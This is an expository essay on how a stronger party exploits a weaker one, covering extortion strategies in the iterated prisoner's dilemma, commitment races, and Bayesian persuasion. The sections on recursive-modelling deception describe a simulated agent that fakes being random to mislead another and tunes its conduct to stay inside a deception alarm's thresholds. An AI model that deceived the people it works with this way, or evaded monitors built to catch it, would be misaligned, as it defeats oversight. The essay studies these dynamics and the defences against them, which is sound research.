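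Memory is more useful against several opponents than against one. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, drew pairs of opponents at random and looked for the best single strategy to use against both. In 152 trials, a strategy that used the last round and each opponent's first two moves never did worse than the best strategy that used only the last round. It often did better, probably because the opening moves helped it tell the two opponents apart.

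The extortioner needs to predict very little, only that her opponent will drift towards whatever raises his score. Glynatsi and Knight studied a player with much better information, who knows exactly how both opponents behave and can choose the best reply. In 1,000 trials, that reply was sometimes close to an extortion strategy and sometimes far from one. The opponents in these trials never changed their strategies, so the player could gain by exploiting their particular habits, whereas extortion exploits an opponent who adapts.

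### Refusing to give in

A player who understands what she is doing can instead defect until she offers better terms. Press and Dyson say that the game then becomes an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. With a factor of 3, refusing hurts her three times as much as it hurts him.

His threat can be a strong one. Suppose that both have a discount factor of 0.9, that they earn 1 each while he refuses, and that she will eventually agree to mutual cooperation at 3 each. Giving in at once is worth 1.91 a round to him. Holding out for *n* rounds is at least as good if

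1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ ≥ 1.91,

so he can afford to refuse for up to seven rounds. She could also try to outlast him. Conceding immediately gives her 3 a round, so she can afford to wait only as long as

1 + 2.73 × 0.9ⁿ ≥ 3,

which is two rounds. She has more to lose from a breakdown than he does, and less to gain by winning the dispute.

These figures matter only if she is still watching him. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, as in the case Press and Dyson describe, he gains nothing by refusing and does best to cooperate. She gains from being able to ignore him, so she may want to stop paying attention even though she understands him better than he understands her.

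The extortioner's advantage lasts only until the other player learns about these strategies. A related strategy lets each player fix the other's average score anywhere between 1 and 3. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion of the paper, Press suggests a treaty under which each player sets the other's score at 3 and lowers it for a while if his or her own score falls. Neither can profit by cheating, because neither controls his or her own score.

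### Extortion against people

People are quite willing to refuse. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired human subjects with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, describes the set-up. The subjects were first-year biology students in Germany, who each played 60 rounds for €0.30, €0.00, €0.50 or €0.10 a round, the same payoffs as above at ten cents a point. Their opponents were computer programs, but the students knew only that they would face the same opponent for many rounds. The strongly extortionate program's probabilities correspond to a factor of 3, and the mildly extortionate program's to 1.5.

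The extortionate programs earned more than every human opponent they faced, but less than the generous programs. The students refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own earnings and lowered the extortionate programs' even more.

The result changes when people know they are playing against a computer and the game goes on long enough. Under those conditions, the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. After some learning, people cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones. This fits the ultimatum interpretation, because people who refuse in order to change an opponent's mind have no reason to refuse a program that can't change. The extra rounds also mattered,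 so knowing about the computer may not be the whole explanation.

Human extortioners have had mixed success against other people. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that their subjects tried to get the larger share, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

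Power can help an extortioner more than predicting the other player well does. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports an experiment in which one player in each group had a stronger position. In the treatment where that player could have a partner replaced, 13 of the 29 strong players behaved as extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other strong players, while their partners got 16.1 instead of 22.1. These partners may have given in because they could lose their place if they refused, and that risk did not depend on which player was better at predicting the other.

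### Extortion in a population

An extortioner who does well against one learner may do badly if others copy her. When two extortioners meet, neither cooperates again after a round of mutual defection, so they earn 1 each from then on. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) concludes that extortion can't take over a population in which successful strategies spread.

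Suppose that everyone else always cooperates, and let *x* be the share of extortioners, with a factor of 3. On average,

an extortioner earns *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 3.73,

a cooperator earns *x* × 1.91 + (1 − *x*) × 3.

Extortion scores higher than constant cooperation while *x* is below 4/9. Above that, extortioners meet each other too often to keep their advantage. At 4/9, everyone averages about 2.5, compared with 3 before the first extortioner arrived. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is one of several strategies that do better against extortioners than constant cooperation does. It repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund find that it drives out extortioners in large populations, because its users cooperate with one another.

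Adami and Hintze suggest that extortioners could survive if they recognised and cooperated with each other, though they expect others to evolve ways around this. In a computer tournament that Dyson mentions in the discussion with Press, an extortion strategy won many of its pairings but had a low total score, while a generous strategy won few pairings but had a high total score. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

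Extortion lasts longer when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Neither side could extort the other when both adapted at the same rate. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually came to use extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts won because they adapted slowly; if they had adapted as quickly as the microbes, they would have begun always defecting to exploit the microbes' cooperation, and the microbes would have stopped cooperating.

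### Dividing ten

The advantage of not responding is even clearer in a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells it with a human and a program that can simulate him completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets as many dollars as they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

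The human doesn't know how the program works, but he has heard that it predicts extremely well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. So he writes 9, the program writes 1, and he gets nine times as much money as the program despite being the worse predictor. He shouldn't write 10, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

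The program predicts his choice correctly, but perfect prediction puts it in the position of the player who moves second. A comment on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about the game, points out that the result would be the same if one player showed the other a number and left the room. The simulated player can come out ahead in the same way in the bargaining game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse.

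The human also has to know that the program can predict him and will take whatever he leaves. Another commenter argues that this makes him a perfect predictor too, at least in this game. That seems right about the outcome, but his prediction is much easier to make because he uses one general fact about the program, while the program has to work through all his thoughts.

The prediction also doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the program predicts him correctly with probability *p*, and when it fails, it assumes he will ask for half and writes 5. Writing 5 gives him 5 for certain. Writing 9 gives him 9*p* on average, which is more whenever *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. Against a program that can't predict him at all, he should ask for half.

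### The strength of a bound party

The economist Thomas Schelling had explained the general principle in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In bargaining, a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom, provided the other side can see that it has done so. One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. If he just says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it. He can show the seller that this is true, so he doesn't need to bluff.

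Creating a real limit gives an honest negotiator a way to drive a hard bargain, because they can be completely open about it. A negotiator who only claims to have a limit has to lie about it or stay silent. Being easy to read even helps, since a predictor can see the limit without a notary or a written contract.

The forum discussion compares Slepnev's game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who faces an all-knowing opponent can resolve never to swerve, and the opponent, foreseeing this, has to swerve. One commenter notes that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. Another replies that the rock has an advantage because it has nothing to lose, but can't really win because it doesn't want anything. Both comments suggest that the advantage comes from being unable or unwilling to respond, not from stupidity as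 such, and a clever party could in principle achieve that too.

### A policy of refusing

A predictor that keeps getting $1 out of $10 could refuse unfair splits. Refusing costs it a dollar once the human has written 9, but if people knew in advance that it would refuse, they would ask for less.

Soares and Fallenstein defend this way of reasoning with an example about blackmail. An honest researcher can perfectly predict a wealthy trading program because he has its source code. He has written a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

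If the program decides what to do after the researcher has released the virus, paying is cheaper than refusing. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus and collects the money. The program does better by choosing the best *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation it might face. If its policy is to refuse even when the virus is already running, it loses nothing, because the researcher predicts the refusal and never releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a rational agent should choose among policies and then stick to the best one. Under causal decision theory, the usual alternative, an agent considers only what its action will cause from now on.

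In this case the weaker party refuses and the stronger party gives up. The program is safe *because* the researcher can predict it.

The remedy works less well for the predictor in Slepnev's game, because a policy of refusing protects a party only from those who can see it or have learned about it. The human there writes 9 without examining the program, on the general assumption that a good predictor will take what he leaves. He would have written 9 whatever its policy was, and if the program refuses, both get nothing.

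Suppose the human thinks there is a probability *r* that the program refuses anything worse than an even split. Writing 9 gives him 9(1 − *r*) on average, and writing 5 gives him 5, so he asks for half only if *r* is at least 4/9. A predictor that deals with many people, or with the same person many times, could raise *r* by refusing often enough to become known for it. In a single meeting with a stranger, it has no chance to build that reputation, so it gets an even split only if the stranger's *r* is already at least 4/9.

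When a party makes its decision can matter too. In a second version of the blackmail story, the researcher copies the program's original code, and the program can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. It would benefit from becoming a program that never pays. But if it considers only what its actions cause, it sees no point in rewriting itself, because that can't alter the copy the researcher is studying. He can tell from the copy that it will reason this way, so he releases the virus. Choosing among policies doesn't help a program that thinks only about causes, because it will conclude that its policy can't affect the copy either. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it must also take into account that the copy runs the same reasoning and will therefore reach the same decision. If it then decides never to pay, so does the copy, and the researcher has no reason to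 release the virus.

### Races to commit

If committing first is profitable, both parties will want to do it. A commenter on the forum post asks why the predictor doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. Such an agent earns nothing against a human who has also written 9. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, described the danger in 2019 as the *commitment races problem*. Each party wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, since what it learns might make giving in look sensible. For the same reason, a predictor may even prefer not to predict. Parties in a hurry may commit before they have thought carefully, and make incompatible demands.

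A simple version of Slepnev's game shows how much this can cost. Suppose that each party can either commit to 9 before learning anything about the other, or stay flexible. A flexible party writes 1 when it meets a committed one, and two flexible parties take 5 each. If the other party commits with probability *h*, then

committing earns 9(1 − *h*),

staying flexible earns *h* + 5(1 − *h*).

These are equal when *h* is 0.8, so each party commits 80% of the time in the equilibrium where both behave alike. They get nothing in 64% of their meetings and average 1.8 each, much less than the 5 they would each get if both stayed flexible. There are also equilibria in which one party always commits and the other always gives way, but better prediction doesn't determine which party commits.

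The calculation also implies that a party does better to commit if it thinks the probability that the other has committed is below 80%. Two parties who each put that probability at 50% will both commit, and both will get nothing. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has stressed this point in writing about conflict between AI systems. A policy can be the best choice given what a party believes beforehand and still lead to a result that everyone regrets, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Likewise, a policy of refusing unfair offers is sensible against parties who are likely to notice it and back down, but it does badly against those who have already committed themselves.

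DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proposed a partial solution in their 2024 paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's program. If the demands clash, the programs can renegotiate and move to an outcome that both players prefer to the breakdown. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player wants a program that can renegotiate. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. This guarantee helps in many conflicts, but in dividing ten, one efficient outcome gives everything to the other player, so the guaranteed amount is zero.

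### Refusing some of the time

Always refusing an unfair offer has another drawback. Two people can sincerely disagree about what is fair, and if each rejects anything less than what they consider a fair share, they will lose deals over small differences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop the decision theory that Soares and Fallenstein defend, proposed that a party should sometimes accept an unfair offer, but with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by being unfair.

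Suppose one party proposes how to divide $10, and the other considers $5 each fair. If the proposer demands $9, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/9, say 54%. The proposer then earns 0.54 × $9 = $4.86 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair proposal. The responder averages only $0.54, but would get nothing by always refusing. If the proposer demands only $6, the responder can accept 83% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.98 and the responder $3.32. An honest disagreement about one dollar therefore prevents only about one deal in six.

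This rule makes greed unprofitable without requiring the responder to predict the proposer. The proposer only has to know the rule, and a party that understands the responder well will know it. The responder can announce it truthfully, and a proposer who can read minds will see that it isn't a bluff. A proposer who doesn't know or believe the rule may still demand 9, and both will then usually get less than they could have.

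The rule also depends on a random choice that the proposer can't foresee. A predictor who knew in advance how the responder's "coin" would land could demand 9 whenever the responder was going to accept, and 5 otherwise. With an acceptance rate of 54%, the predictor would average 0.54 × 9 + 0.46 × 5 = 7.16 and the responder only 2.84. The responder therefore needs the proposer to be able to predict the rule easily but not the coin, for example by tossing a real coin after hearing the offer.

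## How can the stronger party's behaviour mislead the weaker one?

In most of the bargaining games, the weaker party knew roughly whom it was dealing with. But a stronger party can also behave in a way that misleads the weaker one about this, and profit from the mistake without telling a lie. A seller does this on a small scale when she wraps a bad item in the paper she keeps for good ones. The buyer will stop trusting the paper after a bad purchase or two, so to keep misleading him, she has to foresee what he will learn and change her behaviour in time.

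### Why a fixed trick wears out

In poker, if a player relies on a simple trick, such as faking a sign of a bad hand, his opponent soon catches on.

The stronger party might instead bluff by feel, following habits too complicated for the weaker party to work out. The weaker party will still notice that she is losing. If she then changes how she makes decisions, his instincts will no longer work against her, and he will need a lot more practice to build new ones.

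Or he might keep a model of her that he can run to predict her reactions. Whenever she learns something, such as who won a hand, he adds it to the model. If she is about to start treating his confidence as a sign of weakness, he can tell from the model when this will happen, and he switches to acting confident with good hands. Of the three methods, only this one still works when she tries to counter it.

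The argument assumes that she gets information he can't control, such as the cards, but that he sees enough of it to keep his model up to date. It also assumes that he can correct the model's errors by comparing its predictions with what she does. It may not cover every way to deceive someone. She can defend herself by playing erratically enough that his small errors grow into large ones, or by ignoring his manner and playing only her cards. Ignoring him works whatever method he uses, though he may foresee from his model that a bluff would make her stop paying attention.

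The argument also doesn't explain why she can't model him as well as he models her. If she could, she would predict the switch.

### One layer more

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives one possible reason. The agents in its simulations differ in their depth of recursive modelling, which starts at −1:

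| Level | How the agent treats the other party |
|---|---|
| −1 | As part of its surroundings. It reacts to what happens without asking what the other wants. |
| 0 | As a level −1 agent. It works out from the other's actions what the other wants. |
| 1 | As a level 0 agent. It also works out what the other believes about it, and how its own actions will change those beliefs. |
| 2 | As a level 1 agent, which has beliefs about its beliefs. |

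Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it. A level 1 agent's picture of a level 0 agent includes everything the level 0 agent thinks about the level 1 agent. A level 0 agent's picture of a level 1 agent could therefore be accurate only if it contained a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. Limiting each agent to a fixed number of levels avoids this regress, but then no agent can represent one above it.

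A level 0 agent therefore considers only possible opponents who know nothing about its beliefs. It updates those beliefs by Bayes's rule, which moves probability towards the possibilities that best fit the evidence but can't add new ones. So a level 0 agent can play a level 1 agent for any number of rounds without identifying it.

The later published version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), defines deception by four conditions. The deceiver must expect to earn at least as much from deceiving as from any other way of playing. The victim must consider some false description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one. This mistake must lead the victim to act against its own interests. The deceiver must also model more deeply than the victim, so that the victim can't see what is happening.

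None of these conditions requires the deceiver to say anything. The last one is stricter than ordinary usage, because it limits the definition to deception that the victim has no way of understanding. This excludes deception between equals, such as two poker players of the same depth who fool each other.

### A generous first offer

In the main example, a sender and a receiver play twelve rounds of an ultimatum game without talking. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver some number of tenths of it, which the receiver can accept or refuse.

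The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers from 0 to 1, regardless of how the receiver responds. The other two want to keep as much as they can, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. Both start with an offer close to zero, offer more after a rejection, and try to offer less after an acceptance.

If the sender responds to rejections, the receiver should refuse low offers until the sender won't go any higher. But if the sender makes offers at random, the receiver should accept everything, because refusing only loses money.

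A level 1 sender can simulate all of this, so it pretends to be random:

1. It opens with a fairly high offer. The senders that respond to rejections would hardly ever do so, and the receiver concludes that this one is random.
2. The receiver now expects that refusing will make no difference, so it accepts whatever comes.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.5, so a low offer doesn't rule out the random sender.
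4. The receiver goes on accepting until the last round.

In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the receiver believed throughout that the sender was acting at random. A sender that insisted on at least 0.1 for itself kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and one that insisted on at least 0.5 kept 70% more. The sender later recovered many times what it gave up in its generous opening offer.

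The receiver's mistake is clearer when the offers are considered together, because a genuinely random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less in fewer than one game in a million. But the receiver only compares the possibilities on its list with one another and never checks whether even the best of them is a believable explanation.

When the same receiver plays a simpler, level −1 sender, it refuses offers it would be glad to take, and the sender responds by offering more. Alon and colleagues count this as deception too.

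The level 1 sender's plan also depends on there being random senders to imitate, and on receivers treating them better than they would treat a sender they could influence. A seller in the weekly sale could do something similar by changing her price every week for no apparent reason. Once the buyer concludes that she ignores haggling, he stops haggling, and she can gradually raise the price.

### Thinking too deeply

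A level 2 receiver can model a level 1 sender, so it has good reason to be suspicious of a generous first offer. But deeper reasoning about a partner can also hurt. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, matched agents with partners much simpler than the agents assumed. The deeper agents mistook their partners' sincere behaviour for trickery, overreacted, and lost money as a result.

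For example, a friend might not wave back in the street. Someone who models him at level 0 assumes he didn't see them. At level 1, they might think he saw them and chose not to wave. At level 2, they might decide he came to that street to be seen not waving. The loss in the simulations occurred only when the deeper agents believed the other's actions were intentional.

The weaker party therefore can't protect itself just by assuming everyone is cleverer than it is. It does best when it is exactly one level above its partner, and it may not know its partner's level.

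### Hiding which game it is

Alon and colleagues also simulated a zero-sum game in which one player's conduct can reveal a secret. Chance picks one of two games, A or B, and the players then play the same one for twelve rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. In the case that matters here, the row player knows which game it is and the column player doesn't. The numbers are what the row player wins and the column player loses:

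| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players see each other's moves but learn what they have won or lost only at the end. The column player therefore has to work out which game they are playing from the row player's choices.

A level −1 row player assumes that every column is equally likely. In game A, Top would then earn it an average of 2 and Bottom only 2/3, so it plays Top. In game B, it plays Bottom for the same reason. A level 0 column player soon recognises the pattern, plays Middle in game A and Left in game B, and loses nothing.

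A level 1 row player can exploit this. In game A it plays Bottom, as a simple player would in game B. The column player believes that the game is B, chooses Left and loses 4. In the published version, the average difference between the two players' rewards is about 7 points, out of a maximum of 8 in any one round.

A level 2 column player recognises the bluff, so when the row player chooses Bottom in game A, the column player chooses Right and wins 2. The level 1 row player can't model an opponent that would do this on purpose, so it attributes its losses to chance and keeps bluffing. It ends up worse off than a level −1 player that had shown its knowledge openly. Misleading the other party therefore helps only if that party really is weaker, and a party that misjudges this can lose more by deceiving than by being honest.

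### An alarm for opponents it can't model

A weaker party can notice that something is wrong without understanding the deception. Alon and colleagues give their agents an alarm based on this idea. For each kind of opponent on its list, the agent checks whether the opponent's observed actions are typical of that kind, and whether its own earnings are about what that kind would have given it.

In the published version, the agent simulates 200 series of actions for each kind of opponent and compresses each series with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive series compress more than varied ones. If the real opponent's actions compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, they aren't typical of that kind. The agent also compares its total earnings with the simulated totals. It permanently rules out any kind of opponent that fails either check.

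If nobody is left on the list, the agent concludes that it can't model the other player and stops relying on its beliefs about them. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every further offer, so both players get nothing in the remaining rounds. The threat is effective because a stronger sender can foresee these refusals, as with the trading program that refuses to pay a blackmailer.

In the zero-sum game, the agent falls back on *minimax play*, choosing the move whose worst result is least bad. For the level 1 row player in game A, that move is Top, because it can't lose anything by playing Top but can lose 2 by playing Bottom. A player who wasn't hiding anything would also choose Top, so when the row player realises that it is outmatched, its safest course is to stop deceiving. The level 2 column player answers with Middle, and both get 0.

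### What the alarm achieves

With the alarm in place, the level 1 sender in the ultimatum game still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make enough good ones to keep the receiver's earnings in the expected range. The ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A lower ratio doesn't always mean that the receiver is better off. Alon and colleagues use 0.1 a round as the benchmark for a deceived receiver. Against the sender that insists on only 0.1 for itself, the receiver earned twice that with the best alarm settings. Against the sender that insists on half, the receiver earned less than 0.1 at every setting except the loosest, because the alarm went off early and effectively ended the game. The sender also lost a lot, so a sender that foresees this has less reason to try deception, which may help receivers in general but not the one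 whose game has already ended.

The alarm also goes off when nobody is deceiving anyone. The probability of a false alarm over a game with a random sender was just under a half at the loosest settings and almost 1 at the strictest. The receiver would have earned about 0.5 a round by trusting a random sender, and even a loose alarm cut this to about 0.4. The alarm raises the receiver's earnings by at most about 0.1 a round against a deceiver and lowers them by at least that much against a random sender. Leaving deterrence aside, it is worth having only if deceivers are at least about as common as random senders. Alon and colleagues accept that the alarm is too aggressive and find that no single setting works best against every opponent.

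A stronger party that knows how the alarm works can predict exactly when it will go off, and can deceive more carefully to avoid triggering it. In the simulations, the sender kept just inside the limits for as long as this was profitable. When the sender didn't want to make any of the offers that would keep the receiver satisfied, it let the alarm go off. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour.

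A sender can pass the check on patterns by varying its offers, and it loses little by doing so. But to pass the check on earnings, it has to give the receiver roughly what a random sender would have given, so it has much less to gain from the disguise. The quota on the seller's claims worked in a similar way, since the buyer never had to know which claims were false. When the alarm went off in the simulations, the check on earnings had usually triggered it.

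All of this evidence comes from simulations, which make the weaker party's task easier than it would normally be. The weaker party knows exactly which simple opponents exist and how each behaves, so anyone who behaves differently must be a stronger opponent. A person whose expectations were slightly wrong would also see behaviour that matched none of the opponents they knew about, and might stop dealing with someone honest. Even unexpected generosity can set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues are ambivalent about that case, because the generosity may be sincere or may be preparation for a betrayal.

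### Steering someone who learns from results

The receivers in these games reason about who the other party is. Many people and programs take a simpler approach, trying different actions and repeating those that have worked. Game theorists measure such a learner's performance by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by always using the best single action. A *no-regret* learner has an average regret per round that approaches zero over a long game.

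In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a party that knows how a no-regret learner works can earn by playing against it. They compared this with the party's Stackelberg payoff, which is what it could earn by committing to a strategy first.

Suppose that the seller now supplies a restaurant by the crate, and decides each week whether to send good produce or bad. The buyer orders before he knows which it will be. He can take no crates, one or two. The seller's payoff comes first:

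| | No crates | One crate | Two crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good produce | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Bad produce | 0, 0 | 7, −2 | 14, −12 |

Good produce costs her more, so she earns less from it. Two bad crates hurt him much more than one, because his customers start to complain.

If she openly committed to sending good produce half the time, at random, he would be just willing to take one crate. She would then earn (1 + 7)/2 = 4 a week, the most she could earn from any commitment.

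Now suppose that she makes no commitment, and that he has a simple rule. He begins with two crates, and after that he orders whatever would have earned him the most in total so far, choosing the smaller order if there is a tie. She knows his rule, so she sends good produce for 50 weeks and bad produce for the next 50:

| Weeks | Produce | He orders | She earns | He earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Good | Two crates | 100 | 200 |
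| 51–60 | Bad | Two crates | 140 | −120 |
| 61–100 | Bad | One crate | 280 | −80 |
| Total | | | 520 | 0 |

After week 50, ordering two crates has by far the best record, and it takes ten bad weeks to use up that lead. Ordering one crate then has the best record, and it takes forty more bad weeks for ordering nothing to catch up. The stronger party averages a payoff of 5.2 a week, 30% more than the Stackelberg payoff. An extortion strategy also exploits a learner, but it follows the same rule throughout, whereas she profits by changing her conduct halfway.

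He earned 0 over the 100 weeks and has nothing to regret by the usual measure. Ordering nothing or one crate every week would also have earned him 0, and ordering two every week would have lost him 400.

She hasn't told him anything false, and the good produce really was good. Her conduct misled him because his rule gives the first week as much weight as the most recent one in predicting the next. A restaurant owner would surely notice 50 bad weeks in a row, so the example applies better to simple algorithms than to people. But Deng and colleagues point out that several widely used learning algorithms are *mean-based*, like his rule, which means they nearly always pick the action with the best total so far. The other party can predict such an algorithm's next move just by keeping the same running totals.

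### Learning rules that limit the loss

The buyer could have found a weakness in his rule by checking his own records. In the 40 weeks when he ordered one crate, he lost 80, and he would have done better to order nothing. A *no-swap-regret* learner checks, for each action, whether another action would have done better in the rounds when it used that one.

Deng and colleagues prove that in a long game, no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg payoff against a no-swap-regret learner. In the example, such a buyer would hold the seller to about 4 a week. Known methods can turn a no-regret learner into a no-swap-regret one, so a party that learns from results can get this protection without modelling its opponent.

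The same limit applies to every no-regret learner in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and in games where the learner has only two actions. If the restaurant could order only one crate or none, 50 good weeks followed by 50 bad ones would earn the seller 50 × 1 + 50 × 7 = 400, or 4 a week. She can do better only if he can also order two, because the lead that one crate builds up over none during the good weeks is still there when he gives up on two.

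None of these rules keeps the stronger party below the Stackelberg payoff. Deng and colleagues show that the stronger party can get as close to that payoff as it likes against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is pointless. It plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is clearly the learner's best. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff, and a learner that keeps its regret low can't make many such mistakes.

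This isn't necessarily bad for the learner. In the model of the firm with a reputation for honesty, the firm earned its Stackelberg payoff by telling customers the truth about when to trust it. In the crates example, the buyer is barely willing to order a crate when half the produce is good, so he gains almost nothing from the arrangement but doesn't lose by it.

The guarantee can fail if there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the party trying to steer them earns less than its Stackelberg payoff. Learners who adapt to one another can develop patterns of joint play that the usual definition of that payoff leaves out. The steering party can still guarantee itself a payoff whose definition includes these patterns.

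To choose the best commitment, the stronger party also needs to know what the learner wants. If it doesn't know, it has to experiment and watch how the learner adapts. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that this works against any no-regret learner, but may take a very large number of rounds. In one family of games, the number of rounds grows only moderately with the number of actions if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if it is mean-based. A learner with no swap regret limits how much the stronger party can gain, but in these games it also lets that party find out much sooner how to gain that much.

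## Can a party be manipulated by true statements?

The seller who exploits a simple learning rule doesn't have to say anything, but most persuasion involves talking. A stronger party that tells only the truth can still choose which facts the weaker party learns and how to explain them, so the weaker party isn't necessarily safe.

### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor designs the investigation in advance, for example by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him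 to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. He does better with a less accurate one, which incriminates every guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
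| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor never deceives her about the odds. She thinks an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty and a cleared one has none, and she is right both times. Her estimates also average out to what she believed at the start:

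0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

He can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases because each one requires a probability of guilt of at least 0.5. That probability averages 0.3 across all cases, so it can reach 0.5 in at most 0.3/0.5 of them.

But the evidence doesn't make her right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 cleared ones, which is again 70. An accurate investigation would have made her right every time.

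Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain from true statements whenever the listener wouldn't already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't change her decision. For example, a prosecutor loses nothing when evidence favors the defendant if the judge was going to acquit anyway.

The seller in the weekly sale could use the same method. At a price of 6, the buyer needs at least a 60% chance that the item is good. Suppose that she hires an inspector who reports every result to the buyer, and that she chooses the inspector's standards openly. If he passes every good item and two thirds of the bad ones, the chance that an item which passes is good is

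0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6.

She sells in five weeks out of six and earns an average of 3.33 a week, compared with 2 if she told the truth about each item. The buyer would have gained an average of 2 a week from the truth, but he now gains an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 on each purchase, even though she has not misled him about anything.

### What the persuader needs

The prosecutor's method works only if he can't hide or change the result afterwards. Pei notes that the law stops prosecutors from doing this, as well as drug companies that must report their trials to the regulator. Repetition alone is a poorer substitute for such a law. Suppose the seller dismisses the inspector, promises to recommend only two thirds of the bad items, and meets a new buyer each week. Later buyers who learn that she recommended a bad item can't tell whether she was keeping to that rate or ignoring it.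 To hold her to it, they would sometimes have to punish her when she had done nothing wrong. She would therefore earn less than she could by binding herself to that rate, unless the buyers, like the clients of Pei's advisers, were unsure how much she disliked lying.

The persuader also has to know his listener well. The best investigation leaves the judge exactly at her threshold for convicting, so if he planned for a threshold of 50% and hers was 55%, he would get no convictions. In a model by Robertson, the judge minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain, even if her aversion is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. If he plans for 30% and the true figure is 25%, an incriminating result raises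 her estimate only to about 44%, so she acquits everyone.

Better prediction therefore helps an honest persuader, but it helps less when the listener is hard to satisfy. If 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge requires a 0.9 probability of guilt, the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of defendants convicted, compared with 30% by simply revealing the truth.

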